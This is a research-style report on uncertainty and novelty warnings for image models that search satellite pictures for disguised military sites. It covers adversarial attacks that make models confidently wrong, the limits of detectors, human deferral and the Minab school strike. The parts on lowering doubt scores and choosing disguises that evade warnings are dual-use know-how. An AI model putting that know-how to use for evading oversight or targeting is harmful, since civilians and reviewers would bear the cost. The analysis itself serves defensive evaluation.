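In its basic form, conformal prediction outputs a set of labels for each input and guarantees a limit on how often the set leaves out the true label. It is attractive because this guarantee requires no assumptions about the model.

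Suppose a developer has 99 labelled patches that the model did not train on. For each patch, the program calculates a score, which is one minus the probability that the model gave to the true class. It uses the 95th smallest score as a threshold. For a new patch, it scores every class the same way and outputs the set of classes with scores at or below the threshold. If the new patch is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that any ordering of the 100 is equally likely, the score of its true class is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. The set leaves out the true class only when that score is among the five highest, which happens at most 5% of the time.

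This argument fails for a netted hangar because the owner chose how it looks. If the model gives "hangar" a probability of 0.0004, the score for the true class is 0.9996, which will almost always be above the threshold. The program then outputs only "vegetation", and it does the same for the next netted hangar. The 5% limit no longer holds because the ranks of the new patches are not random.

The guarantee can also be useless for rare sites even when nothing has changed. Hangars make up 2% of the invented set, so a program could leave out the true label for every hangar and still be right for 98% of patches. A separate threshold for each class helps, but the true class of a new pixel is unknown. *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* therefore groups pixels by predicted class, which would put a netted hangar in the vegetation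 group.

*Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* reports tests of three segmentation models on street scenes from Lisbon and on COCO, a public set of everyday photographs. The models accept a pixel only if its uncertainty is below the threshold for its predicted class. On COCO, with a target error of 1%, they accepted only 22–30% of the pixels in the "person" group and mislabelled 7–9% of those. The Lisbon results are harder to interpret because one model reportedly mislabelled at least 35% of the accepted pixels for paths, at target errors of 1–10%, but its precision of 0.93 for the same class suggests a much lower error.

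The usual advice is to recalibrate a model's uncertainty estimates when conditions change. For disguised sites, this requires labelled examples of the current disguise, and a site's owner can change the disguise afterwards.

### The limit set by a perfect imitation

If a disguised hangar looks exactly like a wood in an image, any score computed from that image alone will be the same for both, so better calibration would not help. The same reasoning limits how well a score can distinguish them when the imitation is good but imperfect.

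Consider any rule that flags some images and not others. Let N be the share of netted hangars that it flags and W the share of real woods. Let δ be the largest value of N − W that any rule could achieve. Statisticians call δ the total variation distance between the two kinds of image. It is 0 for a perfect imitation and 1 if some rule can separate the two completely. By definition, every rule satisfies

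N ≤ W + δ.

Suppose δ is 0.1 and the operator accepts false alarms on 1% of woods. Then no score can flag more than 11% of the netted hangars, whether it measures entropy, disagreement between models, distance between embeddings or reconstruction error. If all the other vegetation-like patches in the invented set are woods, a score would produce 490 false alarms and flag at most 132 of the 1,200 netted hangars.

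Processing an image cannot increase δ, because any rule for the processed version can be applied to the original by processing it first. Coarsening the pixels or passing the image through an encoder therefore cannot make an imitation easier to detect. Additional data, such as a thermal image or last month's image, can increase δ, so the limit for one set of data may not hold for a larger one.

### How close do real disguises come?

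Most of the disguises described earlier are far from perfect, because they are conspicuous, like tyres and stripes, or leave traces, such as a building's shadow.

Known disguises are a biased sample, however, just as labelled training examples are, so they cannot show how common near-perfect ones are.

Researchers could measure closeness for disguises they build themselves. If a classifier is tested on equal numbers of netted buildings and real woods and is right 80% of the time, δ is at least 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. An accuracy close to 50% would be less informative, because a better classifier might still find a difference.

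Such a measurement would also show how much the warning scores themselves could improve. Neither Lehmann and colleagues nor the other teams whose doubt and novelty scores this report describes tested their scores on satellite images of real disguised sites. Brouwers and colleagues ran the closest test, using camouflaged objects in ordinary photographs.

### Attacks on the doubt score

An opponent may want a wrong label with a low uncertainty score. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports tests of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on 16 datasets. On most of them, very small changes to the image files lowered both accuracy and entropy, so the model made more mistakes while appearing more certain.

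Novelty warnings based on entropy have the same weakness. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025), small changes to images made entropy much worse at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Some of these changes raised the entropy of familiar images, so an opponent could also trigger false alarms over harmless places to use up analysts' limited time.

The standard defence against altered images is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the right label anyway. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared many versions of this defence and found that several made the model more accurate under attack but worse at assigning higher uncertainty to its mistakes than to its correct answers. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) describes a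 related failure, in which an adversarially trained model that was nominally robust to standard attacks performed worse when the attack targeted its entropy.

*AEGIS* (2026) reports that the entropy of its evidential classifier was consistently higher on attacked images, including those with adversarial patches, than on clean ones. But the attacks it lists are general types, and the classifier's entropy may not rise under an attack designed to keep it low.

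These experiments altered image files, so they show a weakness in the scores, but not that an army could exploit it from the ground. A pattern on a roof would have to control both the label and the doubt score, and the printed patterns in the desert trials had trouble controlling even the label.

### Is it easier to detect an attack than to resist it?

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that noticing an altered image and labelling it correctly are closely linked tasks. Suppose a detector labels an original image x correctly and, for every altered version within a distance ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. Anyone who has this detector can build a classifier that correctly labels every altered version within ε/2, without rejecting any.

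The classifier works as follows on an altered image z that lies within ε/2 of x:

1. It runs the detector on z and uses the label if the detector gives one.
2. If the detector rejects z, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts. There is at least one, because x itself is in range.
3. It uses the label of the image that it found. That image is within ε/2 of z, and z is within ε/2 of x, so the image is within ε of x. The detector's label for it must therefore be correct.

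Error-correcting codes have the same property, since a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. The proof is useful for checking claims about detectors, but it does not provide a usable classifier because the search in the second step would take far too long.

Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One detector of altered everyday photographs was reported to be 75% accurate at a certain distance. The theorem then implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at half that distance, where the best known classifier reached 30%. The developers had most likely tested their detectors against fixed attacks and not against an opponent who knew about the detector. The *AEGIS* result needs the same scrutiny.

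Another detector supposedly withstood changes larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to make changes that large can turn one digit into another, and then no detector can do better than chance. This has the same effect as a perfect imitation, except that the attacker alters an image file instead of covering a building.

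The theorem does not cover adversarial patches. A patch is usually measured by how many adjoining pixels it covers, and this measure does not obey the triangle inequality used in the third step, which says that the direct distance between two images is never greater than the total distance through a third. The theorem also fits camouflage nets poorly, because a net replaces every pixel of the roof, and a distance large enough to include that change would probably also include pictures of real woodland. The result is therefore a reason to be sceptical of impressive detection rates, but it does not prove that software cannot detect a real disguise.

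### Finding the patches themselves

The strongest evidence in favour of warnings comes from conspicuous patterns. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) digitally overlaid ten existing adversarial patches, including some from the aircraft study of Adhikari and colleagues, on satellite images. A detector trained to find the patches reached an F1 score of 0.999 on 1,029 test images. An operator could run such a detector alongside an aircraft detector.

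Van Etten then tried to make patches that were harder to find. He generated 24 patches for cars, vans, trucks and buses in drone images and made most of them partly transparent. On average, they lowered the vehicle detector's F1 score from 0.55 to 0.38. A patch detector trained on ten of the patches had an average F1 score of 0.68 across all 24, about 24% higher than the vehicle detector's 0.55, so the patches were easier to find than the unpatched vehicles. Large and opaque patches hid vehicles best but were the easiest to detect.

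The patch detector largely missed two black-and-white patches, scoring only 0.13 and 0.12 on them, while the vehicle detector's score fell to 0.25 and 0.38. Van Etten suggests they were too different from the ten training patches, which he describes as coloured. But he lists two of those ten as grey, and the detector easily found several other grey patches it had not trained on, so colour alone does not explain the low scores.

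These results weaken Adhikari and colleagues' argument for patches as an alternative to traditional camouflage. But a patch detector also depends on its training data, and the two patches it missed show that a new pattern can fall outside that data. None of the 24 patches was designed to evade the detector, so the test was easier than it could have been. The patches were also digital overlays with sharp edges and unchanging colours. Printed patches might be harder to detect, but they might also hide vehicles less well.

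### Training the doubt score to withstand changes

Two methods from 2026 train a model's uncertainty estimates along with its class predictions. Sournac and colleagues use an evidential network, which outputs an α value for each class. During training, they search for small changes to an image that shift the α values most and penalise the network for the shift. If the logarithm of every α changes by at most ρ, each class probability can change by a factor of at most exp(2ρ), and the total evidence by at most exp(ρ). With ρ = 0.1, a probability of 0.60 stays between 0.49 and 0.73.

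The training encourages small values of ρ but does not guarantee them. In tests on small everyday photographs, the method balanced accuracy and useful doubt better than earlier forms of adversarial training. For disguised sites, stability helps keep a high doubt score from falling when an opponent alters the image, but it does not raise a score that is already low because a foliage net looks like ordinary vegetation to the model.

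In *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation*, Zhou, Toussaint and colleagues (2026) add an uncertainty map to the segmentation model SAM 2 and train it on images in which a second network has altered the colours of objects and bent their outlines. These larger changes resemble paint and netting more than pixel noise does. The team trained on one set of video frames and tested on 23 other datasets, one of them aerial images of buildings.

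Their main measure is the share of image areas that are either correct with low doubt or wrong with high doubt. A doubt map unrelated to the errors would score about 50%.

| Training of the doubt map | Share, 23 new datasets | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| No altered images | 55.4% | 0.123 |
| Random noise | 52.2% | 0.126 |
| Standard adversarial training | 52.9% | 0.130 |
| Altered colours and outlines | 63.7% | 0.117 |

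The improvement is modest, and it came with a drop in the share from 86.9% to 81.6% on images like the training data. The second and third rows are consistent with Sournac and colleagues' finding that resistance to attack does not automatically make a model's uncertainty estimates useful.

The test was also easier than a search for hidden sites. For every object, the program gave the model three clicks derived from the correct mask, so the model did not have to locate the object itself. Training used adversarial changes, but the test images came from unfamiliar datasets, not from an opponent trying to keep the model's uncertainty low.

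### What an owner would choose

An owner can evade a novelty score just by choosing a disguise that looks ordinary, without attacking the score itself. The earlier example, in which an owner weighs the chance of discovery against the cost of each appearance, can include this choice.

Suppose the developer has retrained the model on nets and then adds a novelty warning. The warning flags 80% of the striped hangars that the model misses and 5% of the other missed hangars. An analyst checks every flagged site and recognises the hangar. The numbers are invented.

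| Appearance | Cost | Found by the model | Found or flagged | Owner's total with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare hangar | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Striped paint | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Foliage net | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Imitation houses | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Without the warning, the owner would choose stripes, at a total of 0.45. With it, stripes become the worst option, and the owner builds imitation houses at a total of 0.60. The warning has raised the owner's total for hiding the hangars, but the analyst finds only 10% of them and sees almost no alarms, because the owner no longer uses the disguise that triggers the warning. The number of alarms in actual use is therefore a poor measure of the warning's value. To check whether the warning still works, the developer would have to test it on striped roofs, which owners no longer have a reason to paint.

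## What should follow when the model reports doubt?

A doubt or novelty score has no effect until somebody decides how to respond to it. An operator can accept the mask, send the tile to an analyst or order another image. The best choice depends on how rare disguised sites are and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### Setting a threshold

In selective prediction, a program withholds the model's answer when the doubt score passes a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs that still get an answer, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Withholding doubtful answers lowered the risk for SHRUG-FM's burn-scar maps, but did little to lower it for classifiers under heavy simulated cloud.

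Suppose an operator has 10,000 tiles, 20 of which hold disguised sites. A warning flags 80% of the disguised sites and 5% of the other tiles, so it raises 16 true alarms and 499 false ones. Only 3% of the alarms are right. If the program labels every unflagged tile clear, coverage is 95% and risk is 0.04%, because 4 of the 9,485 unflagged tiles hold a site. The risk is low mainly because disguised sites are rare. Calling all 10,000 tiles clear without looking at them would give a risk of only 0.2%.

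Let q be the probability that a tile holds a disguised site, given its score. Let M be the cost of missing a site and F the cost of a false alarm. If a check always reveals the site, checking a tile is worthwhile when

q × M > (1 − q) × F, which is the same as q > F / (F + M).

When a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should check every tile with q above about 1%. That includes the flagged tiles, at 3.1%, but not the unflagged ones, at 0.04%. The warning changes what the operator should do only if a miss is between about 31 and 2,400 times as bad as a false alarm, because below that range no tile is worth checking and above it every tile is.

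Converting a raw doubt score into the probability that a disguised site is present requires knowing how common disguised sites are and how the model scores them, and the sites' owners can change both. The harm from a false alarm also depends on the next step. A false alarm that leads to another satellite image wastes some money and time, but one that leads to an attack may kill people. A threshold that is sensible for ordering an image is therefore unsuitable for choosing a target.

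Jules Hurst makes a similar distinction in a collection published by the Modern War Institute at West Point. He would let recognition software run unsupervised only if the likely harm from a mistake is small relative to the benefit, the harm is reversible, or an operator can limit the risk. A spam filter meets this standard. He gives a naval mine that decides which ships are warships as an example of a system whose mistakes would do far more harm.

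### Deferral rules tested on retinal images

Medical researchers also have to turn doubt maps into decisions. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) trained a network to mark blood vessels in photographs of the retina, then compared rules for deferring doubtful pixels to a person. The study used no satellite images, and each pixel had only two classes.

The doubt scores came from either 30 runs with Monte Carlo dropout or test-time augmentation with six flips and rotations. One rule applied the same threshold to every image. Another deferred a fixed share of each image, starting with the most doubtful pixels. The last rule multiplied the doubt u by a factor that shrinks as the prediction becomes more decisive:

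s = u × (1 − c), where c = 2 × |p − 0.5|

and p is the predicted probability of a vessel. Two pixels with a doubt of 0.05 would score 0.048 if p is 0.52 but only 0.008 if p is 0.92, so the program defers the borderline pixel first.

| Source of doubt | Rule | Pixels deferred | Fall in error rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | One threshold for all images | 33.4% | 26.5% |
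| Monte Carlo dropout | Fixed share of each image | 25.0% | 42.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Weighted by confidence | 10.9% | 48.8% |
| Test-time augmentation | One threshold for all images | 13.2% | 55.1% |
| Test-time augmentation | Fixed share of each image | 25.0% | 79.5% |
| Test-time augmentation | Weighted by confidence | 12.1% | 55.1% |

The choice of deferral rule mattered a great deal for dropout. For test-time augmentation, weighting by confidence saved only about one pixel in a hundred, and the fixed-share rule did better partly because it deferred about twice as many pixels. The best figure also needs caution, because the test set had only 20 images and Maganti reports the figure inconsistently, as a 79.5% fall with 25% of pixels deferred in one place and 75.4% with 30% deferred in another.

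Even at the best setting, most of the pixels sent to a reviewer would be ones the model had labelled correctly. The error rate was 6.4% before deferral and 1.3% among the accepted pixels afterwards, which implies that about 22% of the deferred pixels were mislabelled.

Maganti also tested the doubt scores on unfamiliar data. On two retinal datasets from other sources, the network's Dice score (the same quantity as F1) fell from 0.79 to 0.73, but the doubt scores still ranked wrong pixels above right ones almost as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.85. Maganti concludes that the doubt signal is most reliable on unfamiliar data, but a second test contradicts this. Under mild noise and blur, deferral reduced error by 7.9%, down from 45.6%. Under much stronger noise and blur, it reduced error by 25.0%. Maganti does not explain why deferral helped less under the milder disturbance.

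Maganti proposes measuring the AUROC regularly on a small labelled sample and, if it falls below about 0.70, flagging whole images instead of pixels. For disguised sites, that sample would have to include current disguises. Maganti also warns that no such rule can catch confident errors, such as a thin vessel labelled "background". Confidently missing a hangar under a good foliage net is the same kind of error.

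Some of these findings may not carry over to satellite images. Test-time augmentation was the better source of doubt here, but Landgraf and colleagues found that in fog it caught fewer errors than a plain model. Deferring a fixed share of each image makes sense when every image contains vessels and some mistakes. In a search of 10,000 tiles for 20 sites, deferring a quarter of every tile would give analysts as many pixels as 2,500 whole tiles, nearly all of them ordinary land.

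### Adding a second check

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If it keeps 90% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones, about 14 of the 16 true alarms and 10 of the 499 false ones remain. The share of alarms that are correct then rises from 3% to 59%. But the second check also misses one or two sites, in addition to the four that the first warning never flagged.

This calculation assumes that, among disguised sites and separately among harmless ones, the result of the first check doesn't affect the chances in the second. The assumption fails if the owner chose a cover that works against both sensors, in which case the second check might keep only 40% of the true alarms. It also fails if the harmless scenes that caused false alarms look odd to both sensors, as a half-built warehouse would, in which case the second check might keep 30% of the false alarms.

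| Invented case | True alarms left | False alarms left | Alarms that are right | Sites found, of all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | 14.4 | 10 | 59% | 72% |
| Cover works against both sensors | 6.4 | 10 | 39% | 32% |
| Harmless scenes look odd to both sensors | 14.4 | 150 | 9% | 72% |
| Both problems | 6.4 | 150 | 4% | 32% |

Covers designed for several sensors, such as the multispectral camouflage systems described earlier, are already on the market. But in this example, construction sites lower the share of correct alarms more than better covers do. A developer can measure that problem without any disguised sites by running both checks on ordinary scenes and counting how often they raise false alarms together.

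Using the second sensor only on flagged tiles also misses any site that the first sensor's images give no reason to flag. If all 20 sites are under nets that look like woodland, the warning flags them no more often than other tiles, which is 5% of the time, or one site. The second check can then find at most that one. Running it on all 10,000 tiles would find 18 sites, with about 200 false alarms, but would require 20 times as many images. An operator who cannot obtain that many could at least cover the places where a hidden site is most plausible, such as the areas around known airfields.

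### Other sensors, older images and signs of use

The best second check is one that the disguise was not designed to defeat, or that the owner cannot defeat without giving up use of the site.

| Check | Possible sign of a disguise | Harmless explanation | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Echoes of walls where the optical image shows trees | A farm building under real trees | Covers made to block or scatter radar |
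| Thermal | Heat from an apparent wood | A pump or a forestry camp | Equipment that is switched off |
| Hyperspectral | A leaf-coloured surface without the spectrum of leaves | Artificial turf or a green tarpaulin | Materials that reflect light as leaves do |
| Earlier images | A wood where a building stood last month | A new roof garden | Covers older than the archive |
| Signs of use | Wheel tracks that end at a wood | Logging | Sites that are not in use |

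A program could segment the radar and optical images separately and flag places where the masks disagree. The tests of Clay showed that such a program would need a decoder trained for each sensor. The check also has to suit the size of the target, since Landsat's thermal images are too coarse to show a single hangar.

The measured gains come from related tasks. In Rouet-Leduc and Hulbert's tests with artificial changes, predicting each image from recent ones worked much better than comparing it with the median of those images, so the method of comparison matters as well as access to older images. Smith and Ferrie found that using earlier video frames also helped to flag unfamiliar objects on roads. None of these tests included a disguised site, so the 90% and 2% in the example above remain assumptions.

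Signs of use deserve particular attention because they are hard to suppress. The owner can change a hangar's roof without affecting how the hangar is used, but aircraft still need a taxiway, and crews still need fuel and food. If a supply road ends at a small wood, both appear in the same optical image, so this check may not require another satellite. An analyst or a model of the whole scene can connect the two, but a detector that scores each patch separately can't.

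Older images can also clear a site of suspicion. For example, they may show that a strange roof belongs to a greenhouse villagers built over three months.

### The analyst's part

An analyst spending five minutes on each of the 515 flagged tiles in the example would need 43 hours, and only one tile in 32 would hold a disguised site. After dismissing dozens of false alarms, the analyst may dismiss a real site too quickly. The second check leaves about 24 tiles, which is manageable, but the danger then is automation bias, the tendency to accept a program's output without enough checking.

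Automation bias weakens a human check in the same way that a shared weakness undermines a second sensor. Suppose an analyst who examines every alarm properly recognises all the true ones and rejects 90% of the false ones. One of the 10 false alarms gets through, and 94% of the accepted alarms are right. If the analyst instead accepts half of the alarms without examining them, five or six false ones get through and the figure falls to 72%, though the organisation would still record that a person had approved every alarm.

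Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a warning from Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British policy institute, that people may fail to double-check what an AI system recommends. Many analysts also warned that errors could become more likely as review time shrinks. These are expert judgements rather than measurements. Maganti's study doesn't provide such measurements either, because it compared the deferral rules with known labels and involved no human reviewers. It did not establish how long a review takes, how best to display the deferred areas, or whether clinicians would trust and act on them.

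An analyst who sees "novelty: 0.95" on the display may read it as a 95% chance of a disguise, when the true chance in the example is 3%. "About 1 in 32 tiles with this warning holds a disguised site" is harder to misread, although it is only as accurate as the estimate of how common such sites are. Hurst argues that people who work with an algorithm need to know its approximate accuracy in different situations. Maganti points out that deferring single pixels can produce a map too fragmented for a person to review. Outlining a whole roof would be more practical, and stating whether the score reflects ambiguity or unfamiliarity would help the analyst decide what to request next.

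Spot checks of unflagged tiles are a weak safeguard when sites are rare. A random sample of 100 unflagged tiles has only about a 4% chance of including any of the four missed sites. Supervisors would learn more by mixing known disguised sites into the queue and counting how many the analysts recognise.

### A school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, US forces struck a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports at least 157 deaths, including 120 schoolchildren, while the Arms Control Association reports more than 170. The reported failures concern old records, not camouflage, and the Arms Control Association considers the role of AI unclear. But the case shows how a doubt can fail to reach the people who need to know about it.

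The United States had classified the school as an Iranian naval facility. An intelligence analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. Nobody saw the note, and the military's computer systems did not share the information. In a July letter to the defence secretary, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked why the school stayed on the target list for years after American intelligence had warned that it should be removed. He also asked what formal procedure exists for reviewing a target once somebody raises a concern.

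Air Force Times reports that former military officials blamed the strike on people, not AI, because people had supplied out-of-date data to the Maven targeting system. Opinio Juris argues that asking whether an AI system mistook the school for a target is too narrow, because such systems are part of a larger targeting process. The two views are compatible. A better image classifier would not have helped if the target list kept the old label regardless of what the classifier found.

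A segmentation model's doubt score has little value if it appears on an analyst's screen and then disappears. The program could instead attach it as a warning to the site's record, where it would stay until a named person resolved it.

Following up on doubt is harder when targets must be reviewed quickly. The Decoder reports that Maven, which included Anthropic's Claude model, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. A single team reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have less than 90 seconds for each. Several teams would have more time, but probably not enough to search an archive for an old note every time.

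Fewer people may also be available for such work. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon report on the department's civilian-protection centre. The centre has lost most of its staff and given up its database, and it has been building an AI assistant to speed up the work.

### "Unfamiliar" does not mean "hostile"

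A novelty score doesn't indicate who owns a building or what they intend. A refugee camp, a festival ground or a field under plastic sheeting can score as high as a striped hangar.

Civilians in some places would trigger more alarms than civilians elsewhere. In Ekim and colleagues' tests, even a geographic shift from Western to Eastern Europe was easy to detect. If a training set contains few informal settlements, the detector may flag ordinary homes there simply because of where they are. War adds to the problem because families cover damaged roofs with tarpaulins and put up tents. Harmless objects would then trigger more alarms just when commanders have the least time to examine them.

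A building's surroundings can mislead too. A satellite image in Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) shows the Minab school next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. A check that treats closeness to a base as a sign of military use would have made the school look more like a military site.

Under Article 52(3) of Additional Protocol I, the treaty that permits camouflage, an attacker who is unsure whether a normally civilian object, such as a house or school, is in military use must presume that it is not. A high novelty score may therefore be a reason to look again, but an attacker bound by this rule cannot treat the score itself as evidence of military use. The United States has not ratified the Protocol.

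### An empty mask is not proof of absence

The opposite mistake is to conclude that nothing is there because the mask contains no hangar and the program raised no alarm. How strongly the lack of an alarm counts as evidence depends on how likely the program would have been to raise one if a hangar were present.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that an airfield has a hidden hangar. If the warning flags 80% of disguised sites and 5% of other tiles, getting no warning lowers that chance to 17%. But if the hangar would be under a net that looks like woodland, and the warning flags such nets only 5% of the time, the same rate as for other tiles, getting no warning leaves the chance at 50%. The chance also stays at 50% if the program excludes the site from its search because of cloud or snow. A useful report would therefore separate "searched, nothing found" from "not searched",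 and list the disguises used to test the warning.

Empty masks can also endanger civilians. If a planner uses a building mask to estimate how many people live near a target, the estimate leaves out people whose homes the model has labelled as vegetation. The planner may then underestimate how many people an attack would harm.

### What military rules require

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It contains guidelines meant to make failures less likely and less harmful. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) explains that commanders and operators must use such weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. The directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according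 to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

The original 2012 version, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists decoys and other enemy countermeasures among the causes of failure. It defines an unintended engagement as damage to people or objects that the operators did not intend to target. It is less clear how this definition applies when operators mean to hit a certain building but are wrong about what it is.

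The 2023 revision added a flowchart for reviewing new weapons and a working group to oversee the process, although officials can waive most of the review for an urgent military need, as Breaking Defense reports. It is hard to know how the review treats disguised sites in practice. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the department has shared little about how it applies the directive.

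The directive governs functions in weapon systems, so it may not cover a segmentation model that labels images for analysts. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include software that selects targets and directs other weapons. Even that definition would cover only software that can act without further human intervention. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports on a House proposal that would go further, requiring guidelines for AI that supports or materially influences decisions on force, including target development. Those guidelines could well apply to a mask used to find hidden hangars.

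On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending, so a newer version may have since replaced the 2023 text. The memorandum also requires security and reliability tests of AI systems, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

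Critics fear that the changes will weaken safeguards. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) concludes that a January Pentagon memo apparently dropped the human-judgement requirement, though Liang still described the requirement as part of the directive that summer. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that foreign adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause incidents.

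American allies use similarly general terms. According to a summary by The Cove, an Australian Army website, British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of these phrases specifies how reliable a warning must be or what a reviewer should do when a model is uncertain.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill is more specific. Liang reports that it would require ways for humans to intervene, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central store of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that systems work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". The 2027 budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. When Liang wrote, it was uncertain whether the bill's provisions would pass.

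Ordinary robustness tests would not meet that standard. Skurikhin, Gopalan and Klein (2023), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Quantification of Deep Learning Models*, show what a buyer can measure without access to a model's internal workings. They tested ten classifiers on 6,300 aerial and satellite images, and on copies with altered brightness, contrast and rotation. Pretraining on everyday photographs made all ten more accurate and better calibrated. But an adaptive adversary, unlike changes in sunlight or viewing angle, would target a model's particular weaknesses. To test for this, the test office would need a second team that studies the model's mistakes and chooses the next disguise accordingly.
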